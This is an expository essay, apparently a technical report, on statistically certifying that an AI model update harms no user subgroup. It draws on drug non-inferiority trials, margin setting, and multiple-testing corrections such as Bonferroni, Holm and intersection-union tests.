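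To flag groups, the auditor tests the null hypothesis that each group's disparity is within the tolerance. The auditor computes a p-value for each group and applies a standard correction that limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong. This guarantee is weaker than the one for certifying, and Cherian and Candès choose it because a false alarm does less damage than a false certificate. They applied the method to COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, using records of 6,781 people. They tested for groups whose false-positive rate was more than 5 points above average and held the false discovery rate to 10%. The method flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25.

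A group may go unflagged because it has too little data, in which case it will not be certified either. Balachandran's procedure for model updates distinguishes unflagged groups from certified ones by issuing a certificate when the data show that the loss is below the tolerance, and a separate alarm when they show that there is some loss. The audit continues until the data support one or the other.

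### Testing whether any group is failing

An auditor who only needs to know whether a failing group exists can use one test for the whole population. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2023) developed such a test for risk prediction models in *Is this model reliable for everyone?* A model is calibrated for a group if its average predicted risk matches the event's actual rate in that group. Strong calibration means this holds for every possible group. The test's null hypothesis is that no group's true risk differs from the prediction by more than a set tolerance.

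The auditor trains several models on part of the data to predict where the risk model is wrong. Each model ranks the remaining people from largest to smallest predicted error. The auditor goes down each ranking, adding up the actual errors beyond the tolerance and giving more weight to people with larger predicted errors. If a badly served group exists and the ranking places its members near the top, the total climbs steeply and then levels off or falls. The auditor compares the highest total with those from simulated data in which every prediction is off by exactly the tolerance. When the auditor trains on one part of the data and tests on another, the chance of a false alarm is at most the chosen level, even in small samples.

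Feng and colleagues audited a model that predicts death within a year for patients at a San Francisco hospital, using samples of 4,000 to 8,000 patients and a tolerance of 2.5 percentage points. The test's rejection rate for underestimated risk reached 100%, and further analysis traced the underestimation to patients under 60 whose predicted risk was above 40%. Feng and colleagues compare the burden of proof to "innocent until proven guilty". The test found little evidence that the model overestimated risk for anyone, but that does not certify that it never does.

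### Audits that choose cases as they go

Human graders are expensive, so auditors often choose each case based on earlier results and stop when they have enough evidence. With an ordinary statistical test, this raises the false alarm rate. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem by treating the audit as a series of bets.

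The null hypothesis is that every group above a minimum size meets a required accuracy, say 85%. The auditor starts with a stake of 1, picks a group it suspects, draws a random case from it and bets that the group's accuracy is lower, say 65%. A wrong answer from the model multiplies the stake by 0.35/0.15, or 2.33, and a right answer multiplies it by 0.65/0.85, or 0.76. On average, the stake stays the same if the group's accuracy is exactly 85% and shrinks if it is higher. If the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the stake ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 1 in 20, however the auditor chooses groups and whenever it stops. The auditor can reject the null hypothesis once the stake reaches 20, which takes only four wrong answers if they come at the start.

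A stake that fails to reach 20 proves nothing, so Zhou and colleagues add a second null hypothesis, the auditor's, which is that this auditor's strategy will settle on failing groups within a set number of cases. After that many cases, a second series of bets begins, on the chosen groups doing well. If the stake in this second series reaches 20, the model has passed the audit.

What a pass means depends on the auditor. Zhou and colleagues prove that, as the allowed number of cases grows, a pass implies that no failing group exists, but only if the auditor is certain to find a failing group eventually if one exists. In their experiments, they simulated a model that answered graduate-level science questions and did badly in chemistry. An auditor who knew where to look could prove the failure with 15 to 25 cases, but auditors who followed a sampling plan fixed in advance often passed the faulty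 model. Those passes were formally correct, since the auditors' strategies had not found the problem.

The method also worked on a real system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall but only 58% in its worst category. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without being told what the categories were. All these tests concern a model's accuracy, so a developer would have to adapt them to test the change between versions.

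### Testing a group found by search

A developer who searches the results for the worst-hit group cannot then test that group on the same data as if they had chosen it in advance. Suppose an update changes nothing on average for any of 1,024 separate groups, and the developer runs 150 tasks from each. The standard error for each group is 2.6 points, so the worst-looking group will typically show a loss of more than 8 points by chance.

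The simplest remedy is to search one part of the data for subgroups and test them on the rest, but this leaves less data for each step. *Chiseling* (Cheng, Spector and Janson, 2025) presents a more efficient method, which searches for a group whose average outcome is above a cutoff. For an update, the outcome could be the loss on each task and the cutoff could be 2 points. The null hypothesis for each candidate group would then be that its average loss is 2 points or less.

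The analyst begins with the whole population and usually sets aside a random portion to train a model that predicts the loss. The analyst then removes the requests with the lowest predicted loss, looks at the results for those requests only, retrains the model and repeats. At chosen points, the analyst tests the remaining requests, using part of the total error allowance each time, and stops at the first rejection. Because the analyst chose the group using only data from outside it, the remaining requests are a random sample of that group. The chance of reporting a group whose average loss is not above the cutoff is at most the total error allowance, whatever prediction model the analyst uses. This guarantee is exact for yes-or-no outcomes and approximate in large samples for others, including differences between two versions.

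Cheng and colleagues scored each reported group by its size and by how far its average exceeded the cutoff. In simulations with yes-or-no outcomes, their method's best results were 40% to 150% better than those of the next-best method. They also reanalyzed a US survey with 36,501 responses, in which support for a spending program was about 35 percentage points higher when the question called it "assistance to the poor" instead of "welfare". With a cutoff of 45 points, the method found a group of about 4% of respondents in which the difference was 50 points.

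If the search finds no group with a loss above 2 points, the developer has again certified nothing. The developer could reverse the burden of proof by searching for a group in which the candidate's change is above −2 points. Rejecting the null hypothesis would then certify that group, but only on average, and the search would have excluded the requests on which the candidate was predicted to do worst. A developer might use such a result to release the candidate only for requests in that group.

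The search may find harm in a group that is not on the certificate's list. The certificate could still be correct for the 20 listed groups, but the developer would now know about a loss it does not cover. The developer should publish that finding with the certificate, add the group to the list for the next candidate, and test that candidate on fresh requests.

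## Set the margin for each harm

After listing the subgroups, the developer has to decide how large a loss to accept in each. So far, the running example has used a margin of 2 percentage points without justification. Drug regulators expect a margin to be justified and have a standard way of deriving one from past trials, but only part of that method works for model updates.

### How drug trials set a margin

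A non-inferiority trial usually has no placebo group, so if the new drug is slightly worse than the old one, the trial alone cannot show that it is better than placebo. The FDA therefore uses two margins. M1 is the entire effect over placebo that past trials reliably show for the existing drug. M2 is the largest loss of effect that would be acceptable for patients. M2 can never exceed M1, even if doctors would tolerate a larger loss, because a drug that falls short by more than M1 may not work at all.

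The FDA's evaluation of reteplase, a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks, shows the two steps. In placebo-controlled trials, the existing drug, streptokinase, had lowered mortality by about 2.6 percentage points. M1 was the lower confidence limit of that estimate, 2.1 points. A new drug had to keep at least half of M1, so M2 was 1.05 points. The reteplase trial ruled out an increase in mortality of that size relative to streptokinase, and the FDA approved the drug.

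Missing M1 is worse than missing M2. A trial that cannot rule out a loss of M1 gives no assurance that the drug has any effect. But the FDA may accept a trial that narrowly misses M2, for example by ruling out a loss of more than 52% of the benefit when the planned margin was 50%. A developer that has promised its users a specific margin has less freedom to accept a near miss.

In an example from the EMA's 2025 draft, the existing drug beat placebo by 13 units in past trials, with a 95% interval of 10 to 16. The largest possible margin is the lower limit, 10. A margin of 4 preserves at least (10 − 4)/10 = 60% of the benefit. In the new trial, the new drug beats the old one by 5, with an interval of −1 to 11. The new drug passes because −1 is above −4.

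This reasoning depends on the constancy assumption, which is that the existing drug's effect over placebo is about the same in the new trial as in the old ones. Suppose the effect has shrunk from 13 to 3. A new drug that is 3.5 units worse than the old one is then worse than placebo but still within the margin of 4. Such changes are plausible. The FDA gives the example of ACE inhibitors, a class of heart failure drugs that researchers tested before other effective drugs became part of standard care. Nobody knows whether ACE inhibitors would add as much to today's treatment. Requiring a new drug to preserve a good share of the existing drug's benefit gives some protection in case that benefit has shrunk.

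The calculation above uses the fixed-margin method, which turns the past trials into one number and then tests the new trial against it. The synthesis method combines the old and new data into a single estimate of the new drug's effect over placebo. Both give an estimate of 5 + 13 = 18 in the EMA's example, where the standard error is 3.06 for the new trial and 1.53 for the past ones. The fixed-margin method in effect adds the two standard errors, which gives 4.59 and an interval of 9.0 to 27.0. The synthesis method takes the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 3.42 and an interval of 11.3 to 24.7.

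The fixed-margin method is therefore harder to pass. With these standard errors, to show that it preserves 60% of the old drug's benefit, a new drug would have to beat the old one in the trial by about 2.0 units, compared with 0.9 under the synthesis method. The extra strictness allows for small failures of constancy. A model update needs a fixed margin in any case, because the certificate guarantees that users' loss is below a stated number, which the synthesis method does not produce.

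The consultation on the EMA's draft closed on May 31, 2026. The EMA still lists the guideline as a draft, so its recommendations could change.

### What would count as a placebo?

For a model update, the part of the placebo could go to having no assistant, to an older version or to a rival tool.

Suppose people in one group complete 50% of their tasks without an assistant and 80% with the incumbent. If the developer knew these rates precisely, M1 would be 30 points, and a rule that preserved half the benefit would allow a loss of 15. A candidate could then pass even if the group completed only 65% of its tasks with it. The EMA rejects the same reasoning for drugs, because a large effect from the existing drug does not imply that a large loss is acceptable.

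The comparison with no assistant is more useful as an upper limit on the margin for groups that the assistant barely helps. If a group completes 49% of its tasks alone and 50% with the incumbent, the benefit is 1 point. A 2-point margin would allow a candidate that leaves the group worse off than with no assistant, so that group's margin should be below 1 point.

An older version is much easier to test because the developer can run it on today's tasks alongside the incumbent and the candidate, and so does not need the constancy assumption. The EMA considers this kind of three-arm trial the best design scientifically, but it is often hard to justify in medicine because some patients have to take a placebo. Running an old model on stored requests avoids this problem because no user has to rely on its answers.

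The problem with using an older version is that the margin then depends on how much the last update helped. A group that gained 10 points last time could lose 5 this time, while a group that gained nothing would have a margin of zero. With a margin of zero, a candidate exactly as good as the incumbent would pass only 2.5% of the time, however much data the developer collected.

A margin based on a rival tool at least reflects a choice that users have. If the current model solves 80% of a group's tasks and a free rival solves 78%, a loss of more than 2 points would make switching worthwhile. But users may not know about the rival, or their employer may not allow it, and the rival's success rate changes whenever its developer updates it. This approach would also give the widest margins to the groups with the worst alternatives. A group whose best alternative solves 60% of its tasks could lose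 20 points before switching made sense.

So I don't think any of these comparisons can justify the margin for an ordinary loss of quality, although the first can show that a margin is too wide. The margin has to be based on how the loss would affect users. The EMA takes a similar position for trials meant to show that a new drug is not much worse than an old one. It asks companies to relate the margin to outcomes that matter to patients, cite earlier trials in which a difference of a given size did or did not matter, and consult experts or patient representatives.

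### Working back from the cost of a failed task

*AMBITION-cm*, the protocol for a trial of treatments for fungal meningitis in sub-Saharan Africa, derives a margin this way. The first stage compared how quickly different regimens clear the fungus. The researchers expected standard treatment to reduce the fungus count by about 0.5 log units a day, or roughly a factor of three. Data from more than 500 earlier patients suggested that deaths did not rise notably until the rate fell below 0.3, so the researchers accepted a loss of up to 0.2.

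A developer can do something similar with the time that failures cost. Suppose each user in a group gives the assistant n = 30 tasks a month, and each failed task costs c = 10 minutes to notice and redo. The developer interviews people from the group, who say that they could tolerate losing up to L = 6 minutes a month. If the success rate falls by m, each user loses an extra n × m × c minutes, so the margin is

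m = L/(n × c) = 6/(30 × 10) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points.

The developer can get n from its logs and c from timing a sample of users, but L is a value judgment. Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes* reports a similar complaint from drug companies about M2, which they found "vaguely" and "subjectively" defined in the FDA's 2010 draft. The final version did not provide a new definition. If the developer states L in minutes per month, people who disagree with it can work out the margin they would set. Someone who thinks a user should lose at most 3 minutes a month, for example, would set it at 1 point.

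The margin shrinks as the time lost per failure grows. If users who rely on a screen reader need 25 minutes to redo a failed task, their margin falls to 0.8 points. If 2% of failures go unnoticed and each of those wastes five hours, the average time lost per failure rises from 10 minutes to 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 300 = 15.8 minutes, and the margin falls to about 1.3 points.

Using the average time lost per failure also assumes that the candidate fails in the same ways as the incumbent. Suppose the candidate's only new failures are the unnoticed kind. A drop of 0.1 percentage points in the success rate would then lose each user 30 × 0.001 × 300 = 9 minutes a month, which is more than the 6 minutes they agreed to, even though the drop is well within the margin. A serious kind of failure therefore needs its own outcome and margin. The FDA similarly expects a stricter M2 when treatment failure has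 irreversible results, such as death.

### Absolute and relative margins

A margin in percentage points can be far too loose for a rare harm. Suppose the assistant gives dangerous medical advice in 0.1% of a group's conversations. A 2-point margin would allow that rate to rise to 2.1%, 21 times as high.

A relative margin limits the ratio between the two versions' rates instead. With a maximum ratio of 1.3, the rate of dangerous advice could rise from 0.1% to at most 0.13%.

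Relative margins are also more reliable when the underlying rate changes. After the reteplase trial, the FDA stopped using an absolute margin for clot-dissolving drugs because heart attack patients were surviving more often even without them. If streptokinase still prevented the same proportion of deaths, it now prevented fewer deaths per hundred patients, and the old M1 of 2.1 points was too large. For the next drug, tenecteplase, the margin was a mortality ratio of 1.14 relative to the existing treatment. The trial's upper confidence limit was 1.104, and the FDA approved the drug.

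Model developers should expect the same problem, since failure rates tend to fall as models improve. A developer that keeps its original margin in percentage points therefore allows a larger and larger relative increase in failures.

Relative margins, by contrast, are too loose where failure is common. The table compares a 2-point margin with a maximum ratio of 1.1.

| Incumbent's failure rate | Highest rate allowed by 2-point margin | Highest rate allowed by ratio of 1.1 | Stricter margin |
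|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 0.11% | Ratio |
| 5% | 7% | 5.5% | Ratio |
| 20% | 22% | 22% | Same |
| 50% | 52% | 55% | 2 points |

A developer can require the candidate to meet both margins, but testing a strict ratio for a very rare harm may take an enormous number of conversations.

The FDA used relative margins to limit the cardiovascular risks of diabetes drugs. Under the FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), a company had to compare the rates of heart attacks, strokes and other cardiovascular events between patients on the new drug and a control group. Before approval, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio had to be below 1.8. If the upper limit was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company generally had to run a further trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3.

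A developer could copy this two-stage design by applying one limit before a small release and a stricter one before a full release, but the first users would have less protection. The FDA also warned that an estimated ratio of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper limit was below 1.8. The same caution would apply to a candidate that meets its margin but is clearly worse than the incumbent.

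The FDA withdrew these limits in March 2020. According to its Federal Register notice (2020), none of the completed trials had found an increased risk of ischemic events, which result from restricted blood flow, and some had found a reduced risk. The FDA's draft replacement, *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), has no fixed risk ratio. It recommends at least 4,000 patient-years of exposure to the new drug in late-stage trials, and minimum numbers of vulnerable patients: 500 with chronic kidney disease, 600 with cardiovascular disease and 600 over 65.

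Minimum numbers for each group are a good idea for model evaluations too, but they cannot replace a margin. In the running example, even 600 tasks would usually be too few to rule out a 2-point loss. The FDA also had more than a decade of trials to draw on when it dropped the limits. A developer would need a similar record of harmless updates to make the same argument, and a record for one kind of update might be weak evidence about another kind.

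### Wider margins for worse results

Regulators once set wider margins for antibiotics with lower cure rates. The 1992 version of the FDA's *Clinical Development and Labeling of Anti-Infective Drug Products* set the margin at 10 percentage points if the better of the two drugs cured at least 90% of patients, 15 points if it cured 80% to 89%, and 20 points if it cured 70% to 79%. This rule became known as the step function.

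Shlaes and Moellering (2002) write in *The United States Food and Drug Administration and the End of Antibiotics* that the steps reflected the size of trial each cure rate would require, not scientific reasoning. Their source was a personal communication from a drug industry association, and one of them worked for a drug company, so this is not strong evidence. But their explanation fits the arithmetic, because trials need more patients when cure rates are closer to 50% and results vary more. The table shows roughly how many patients each arm of a trial would need for a 90% chance of success if the two drugs were equally good.

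| Cure rate | Step-function margin | Failure rate could rise | Patients per arm, step function | Patients per arm, 10-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 points | from 10% to 20% | 190 | 190 |
| 80% | 15 points | from 20% to 35% | 150 | 340 |
| 70% | 20 points | from 30% to 50% | 110 | 440 |

The wider margins more than made up for the extra variation, so the trials with the lowest cure rates could be the smallest. The margin also changed abruptly, widening by 5 points if the better drug cured 89% of patients instead of 90%. Because the margin depended on the cure rates observed in the trial, it was not fixed in advance, which pushed the type I error rate above its intended level. By early 2002, the FDA had dropped the rule and was asking companies to propose and justify a margin.

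A milder version might set the margin at 1 point for groups with a success rate of at least 90%, 2 points for those in the 80s and 3 points for those in the 70s. If English speakers, at 92%, lost the full 1 point and Welsh speakers, at 74%, lost the full 3, the gap between them would grow from 18 points to 20. A group at 80% that lost 2 points would drop into the next band, where it could lose 3 more in the following update.

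In relative terms, the step function was stricter for low cure rates. It let the failure rate double at a cure rate of 90%, but rise by only two thirds at 70%. Users, however, notice additional failed tasks. At 30 tasks a month, a 3-point loss means about 11 more failures a year for each Welsh speaker, while a 1-point loss means fewer than 4 for each English speaker. The formula based on how much harm a failure does leaves out the current success rate, so it does not allow a subgroup a larger loss because its service is already poor.

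### Equal or group-specific margins

Giving every group the same margin is easy to explain and leaves the developer no room to bargain over each group, but the same loss in percentage points can harm some groups more than others. Suppose each failure wastes 10 minutes and the limit for every group is 6 wasted minutes a month. A group that sends 30 tasks a month should then have a margin of 2 points, while a group that sends 60 should have a margin of 1 point.

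Group-specific margins can reflect such differences, but they also give the developer more ways to favor its own candidate. It may already suspect which groups the candidate serves badly, and it knows which groups have little data. A reasonable compromise is to set one maximum margin for all groups and allow exceptions only when they are stricter. The developer would have to give a reason for each exception, such as unusually serious failures or a small benefit over having no assistant. Someone who gives extra weight to the worst-off might also tighten the margin for groups with the lowest success rates.

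Stricter margins require much more data, and the groups with the strongest case for them, such as users of assistive software, are often small. An update that is harmless to such a group, or would even help it, is then more likely to fail. I would still start from the margin that the consequences justify, because a certificate with a looser one would not rule out harm that matters to these users.

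### Margins chosen for convenience

When data are scarce, the easiest way to pass is to widen the margin. With only 150 tasks from a group, the developer in the running example would need a margin of about 8 points to give a harmless candidate a 90% chance of passing. *Reserve antibiotics*, a 2025 article, reports that antibiotic trials also use large margins because there are few eligible patients with drug-resistant infections, and that margins now range from 10 to 20 points depending on the infection.

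The EMA objects to this in its draft. If no trial of a feasible size can rule out a loss that matters, the EMA considers it bad practice to pick an arbitrary margin that such a trial can meet. It says the company should instead acknowledge that it cannot show non-inferiority to the expected standard.

The best reply is that an unachievable margin can leave patients without a treatment. The FDA lets companies consider practicality when they set M2. In large cardiovascular trials, it rarely sees a margin stricter than half of the existing drug's benefit, even where a stricter one might be clinically reasonable, because the trials would be too big. Shlaes and Moellering argue that regulators' requests for 10-point margins in antibiotic trials probably contributed to the decisions of Lilly and Bristol-Myers Squibb to stop looking for new antibacterial drugs. The meningitis protocol is a more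 sympathetic case. For deaths within ten weeks, it allowed a loss of 15 points from an assumed efficacy of 75%. The researchers cited how many patients they could recruit, but also how limited the supply of standard drugs was in much of Africa. A somewhat less effective treatment could still greatly help patients who would otherwise not get the standard one.

This reply is weaker for most model updates, because users can keep the incumbent if the candidate fails. It is stronger if the incumbent has a dangerous security flaw or the developer can no longer afford to run it. Even then, the developer can release the candidate and state that it could not certify the candidate for certain groups. Widening the margin until those groups pass would hide this uncertainty from them.

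The EMA also objects to widening a margin on the expectation that the new drug will be better in some other way, such as having fewer side effects, because that advantage is only an assumption at the planning stage. The FDA allows a wider M2 for a drug that is easier to tolerate or has another important advantage. Patients may prefer such a drug even if it works slightly less well, and a strict margin could keep it from them. The EMA can still accept such a drug, but it asks the company to test the advantage as a separate outcome. Regulators can then weigh the advantage, once the trial has demonstrated it, against a modest loss of efficacy.

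The EMA's approach seems better suited to model updates, where a promised advantage is often quick to measure. Suppose the candidate is expected to save 20 seconds on each of a user's 30 monthly tasks. The total saving of 10 minutes would outweigh the 6 minutes lost if the success rate fell by 2 points. The developer could use total time spent as the outcome, set a margin in minutes and test it in every group. It should not double the margin for success just because its engineers expect a faster model. Time saved by one group also cannot justify a wider margin for another, since the certificate must hold for each group separately.

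## Control false releases across many subgroups

The developer has to run a test for each of the 20 groups on the list, using that group's margin, and each test can produce a false positive. *Points to Consider on Multiplicity Issues in Clinical Trials* (2002), from the European regulator then called the EMEA and now the EMA, gives a 12% chance of at least one false positive in five independent tests at 2.5%. For 20 such tests, the chance is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the error rate by the number of tests. Each group would then have to pass at 2.5%/20 = 0.125%, and its lower confidence limit would lie 3.02 standard errors below the estimate instead of 1.96.

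A certificate that covers every group doesn't need this correction. If the developer releases the candidate only when all the groups pass, it can test each one at the full 2.5%. The chance of a false release is still at most 2.5%, whether the list has 20 groups or 2,000.

### Why each group can have the full error rate

Extra tests raise the risk of a false claim only if they provide extra ways to succeed. The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) illustrates this with trials that measure several outcomes, or endpoints. A burn treatment might succeed by either speeding up wound closure or reducing scarring. If it does neither, a false positive on either endpoint would still count as success, so the error rate rises from 2.5% to about 5%, and with ten endpoints to about 22%. By contrast, a company testing a migraine drug may have to show that it relieves both pain and the patient's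 most bothersome other symptom. A false positive on one endpoint is then not enough, and the FDA requires no correction.

Statisticians call a test that passes only if every one of its component tests passes an intersection-union test. Its null hypothesis is that at least one group's loss reaches or exceeds the margin, which is the union of 20 separate null hypotheses. The alternative is that all 20 losses are below their margins, which is an intersection. Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, used the example of upholstery fabric that must meet standards for strength, colorfastness and fire resistance. He proved that testing each property at the full error rate keeps the risk of accepting bad fabric at or below that rate. For a model update, the proof goes as follows:

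1. Suppose the candidate is harmful. Then at least one listed group loses more than its margin. Call that group Welsh speakers.
2. The developer releases the candidate only if every group passes, so a release requires the Welsh test to pass.
3. That test would be making a type I error, which happens at most 2.5% of the time.
4. The other 19 tests can block a release that the Welsh test would have allowed, but they cannot cause one that it would have blocked. The chance of release is therefore at most 2.5%.

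The proof holds however the groups are related, even if one person belongs to several groups or the same tasks count toward more than one. But it requires each group's test to be valid. Zhang and colleagues warn that tasks from the same document, writer or batch of annotations may not be independent, so the usual standard error can be too small.

The 2.5% is the chance that a harmful candidate passes, not the share of released candidates that are harmful. Suppose a developer tests 100 candidates over several years. Half harm a group by just over the margin and pass 2.5% of the time. The other half are harmless but pass only 20% of the time because data are scarce. On average, the developer would release 10 harmless candidates and 1.25 harmful ones, so about 11% of its releases would be harmful.

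### Could each test be more lenient?

Requiring every group to pass makes it harder to release a harmless candidate, which is a reason to consider relaxing the individual tests. Niehaus, Viviano and Wüthrich (2022), in *Comment on "Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials"*, point out that if a drug has no effect on either of two independent endpoints, its chance of passing both tests is 0.025 × 0.025, or 0.0625%. They calculate that testing each endpoint at the 15.8% level would raise the overall error rate to 2.5%. *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021) describes intersection-union tests as conservative for the same reason, and *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) suggests that researchers may raise the error rate of each test to recover power.

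This calculation assumes that the drug fails on both endpoints. Berger showed that the worst case is a product that barely fails one standard and does very well on all the others. The other tests then almost always pass, so the overall error rate equals that of the test for the failed standard. At 15.8% per test, a developer would release such a candidate 15.8% of the time. The same adjustment for 20 independent groups would set each test's error rate at 0.025^(1/20), or 83%.

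An update that helps most groups and harms one is close to this worst case, and is the main kind a certificate is supposed to catch. The FDA also refuses to let companies raise the error rate for each endpoint, even from 5% to 6% or 7%.

### Several harms in each group

The developer may want to test each group for failed tasks, wrongful refusals and dangerous advice, which makes 60 tests for 20 groups. If the candidate has to pass all of them, each test can keep a 2.5% error rate, because a harmful candidate exceeds the margin in at least one test and has at most a 2.5% chance of passing that one. If passing any one of its three tests were enough for a group, the error rate for that group could reach 7.5%.

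Combining the three harms into one score would reduce the number of tests, but it could hide a serious loss. The FDA warns that a composite endpoint can improve overall while its most important component gets worse.

Spotify applies similar reasoning to product changes. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes a rule under which the company releases a change only if at least one success metric improves significantly and every guardrail metric is non-inferior. In one example, a change is meant to increase music listening time, and podcast listening is the guardrail. Since any one success metric is enough, Spotify divides the error rate among them, but it tests each guardrail at the full rate. A model developer that would accept an improvement on any of four measures could similarly test each measure at 0.625% and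 each group's loss at 2.5%.

Spotify also blocks a change if any of these metrics is significantly worse. A developer could use the same veto to stop a candidate whose interval runs from −1.8 to −0.4, which is within the margin but clearly a loss. Schultzberg and colleagues prove that adding such vetoes can only lower the chance of a false release.

### Correcting a test for harm makes release less safe

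A correction for multiple tests makes each null hypothesis harder to reject. In a non-inferiority test, the null hypothesis is that the update harms the subgroup, so the correction makes release harder. If the null hypothesis is instead that the loss is acceptable, as in a test for harm, the correction makes it harder to stop a harmful update.

Suppose the developer in the running example uses the no-detected-harm rule with 150 tasks per group. Without a correction, the developer blocks release if any group's estimated difference is below −7.1 points. With a Bonferroni correction for 20 groups, the threshold falls to −9.8. A group that truly loses 5 points would then pass about 97% of the time, up from 79%. The EMEA says that when researchers use many tests to flag possible risks of a drug, adjusting for multiplicity is "counterproductive for considerations of safety".

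Zhang and colleagues measured this effect by extending their simulation from one group to 8 and then 32, with 512 observations in each. On each observation, the candidate scored either 0.2 higher or 0.2 lower than the incumbent. The first group's true loss was still just over the tolerance, and every added group had a true gain of 0.08. The table shows how often each rule released this harmful candidate in 20,000 trials.

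| Rule | 1 group | 8 groups | 32 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 41.2% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
| No detected harm, corrected for number of groups | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Exact non-inferiority test, uncorrected | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Exact non-inferiority test, corrected for number of groups | 2.9% | 0.3% | 0.05% |

With one group, the no-detected-harm rule blocked the candidate if the estimated loss was more than about 0.034. With 32 groups, the correction raised that threshold to about 0.046, more than twice the tolerance. The uncorrected non-inferiority test stayed below its 5% target throughout. When Zhang and colleagues let the 32 groups share half or all of their underlying randomness, this test still released the harmful candidate in 2.8% of trials.

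Correcting the non-inferiority test made false releases even rarer, but it also made correct releases much rarer. When all 32 groups had a true gain of 0.01, the uncorrected test released the candidate in 23.9% of trials, and the corrected test almost never did.

The usual reason for correcting tests for harm is to avoid false alarms. If an update changes nothing, 20 independent tests for harm at 2.5% will raise at least one alarm about 40% of the time. Spotify corrects its tests for harm, which is safe because a change must also pass the non-inferiority tests. The correction means that tests for harm block fewer releases, but this cannot raise the chance of a false release above the limit set by the non-inferiority tests. The correction is dangerous when the release decision depends only on tests for harm.

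### Certifying some groups but not others

A developer might switch only the groups that pass the test to the candidate model, or publish a list of those groups. Each group tested is then another chance to make a false claim, so the developer must correct for multiple testing to limit the chance that any group passes by mistake.

Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, improved on Bonferroni by relaxing the threshold after each success. The analyst ranks the groups by p-value, which here is the chance of a result at least this favorable if the group's true loss equaled its margin. With five groups, the smallest p-value has to be at most 2.5%/5, the next at most 2.5%/4, and so on. The analyst stops at the first failure. Suppose five language groups give these results:

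| Group | p-value | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.10% | 0.50% | Certified |
| Spanish | 0.55% | 0.625% | Certified |
| Polish | 0.70% | 0.83% | Certified |
| Welsh | 1.80% | 1.25% | Not certified, stop |
| Bengali | 2.20% | Not tested | Not certified |

Bonferroni would have certified only English, because it holds every group to 0.50%.

Suppose that two of the five groups are harmed. By the Bonferroni argument, the chance that either has a p-value of 1.25% or less is at most 2.5%. If neither does, the analyst can certify at most the three harmless groups before reaching a harmed one. The threshold at that point is at most 2.5%/2 = 1.25%, so the procedure stops without certifying the harmed group. The chance of certifying any harmed group is therefore at most 2.5%. The same reasoning applies to any number of harmed groups and any dependence between the p-values.

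Holm's procedure never certifies fewer groups than Bonferroni. In one of Holm's examples, with ten tests at a 5% error rate, four effects were absent, four were very large and two were moderate. Holm's procedure detected both moderate effects 56.5% of the time, compared with 43.9% for Bonferroni.

All five p-values in the table are below 2.5%, so a developer that had committed to releasing the candidate to everyone or no one could have released it to all five groups. Holm's procedure certifies only three. The all-or-nothing rule can certify more groups here because it never certifies only some of them. If the Welsh p-value had been 3%, the all-or-nothing rule would have certified no groups, while Holm's procedure would still have certified three. The developer therefore has to choose between the two before seeing the data.

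The Hochberg procedure, which the FDA also describes, avoids this choice in some cases. It uses Holm's thresholds but starts with the largest p-value. If that is at most 2.5%, it certifies every group. If not, it compares the next largest with 1.25%, and so on until a group passes, then certifies that group and all those with smaller p-values. In the example, it would certify all five groups. The FDA warns that the procedure can exceed the intended error rate when some tests are negatively correlated. It is valid for independent tests, which the developer would have if it drew separate tasks from separate groups of users.

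Another option is to fix the order of the groups in advance, test each at the full 2.5% and stop at the first failure. The EMEA accepts this for endpoints. With this method, the developer would also have certified all five groups here, but would have certified none if the first group had failed.

Niehaus and colleagues question whether decisions about different subgroups need a joint correction. They see approving a drug for men and approving it for women as separate decisions, because evidence that it works for men is neither necessary nor sufficient to approve it for women. They also point out that the FDA makes so many decisions that at least one is almost certainly wrong, yet nobody would want it to correct for all of them together.

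This is a reasonable argument for switching each group separately. If Welsh speakers are harmed, their chance of being switched by mistake is at most 2.5%, however many other languages the developer tests. But a certificate is a single claim about every group on its list. If all 20 groups had losses at their margins, a list made without correcting for multiple tests would include at least one of them about 40% of the time. A developer that doesn't correct should say that its error rate applies to each group separately.

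### Publishing intervals for every group

Readers of a certificate will want to see each group's interval as well as the final decision. The developer can base the release on ordinary intervals, but it cannot say with 97.5% confidence that all 20 lower limits are correct. If the groups are independent, the chance that all 20 are correct is about 60%. This matters if someone picks the group with the highest lower limit and announces that the update helped it.

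Bonferroni intervals solve the problem by using the multiplier of 3.02 for every group. With 2,400 tasks and an estimated difference of zero, the lower limit falls from −1.27 to −1.95 points. Resampling methods such as Cherian and Candès's can give narrower intervals when groups overlap.

As Holm pointed out, his procedure does not make these intervals narrower, so they can appear to contradict its certification decisions. In the example with five languages, the Bonferroni lower limits for Spanish and Polish speakers would fall just below −2 points, although Holm's procedure certified both groups. Schultzberg and colleagues chose Bonferroni partly so that Spotify's teams could read the result for each metric directly. A developer that uses Holm's procedure should explain that the certification decisions do not come from the published intervals.

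### Choosing among several candidates

Developers usually choose among many possible updates, such as different training checkpoints or system prompts. If they test all of them and release any that passes, each harmful candidate raises the chance of a false release. If ten candidates are harmful and each independently has a 2.5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 22%.

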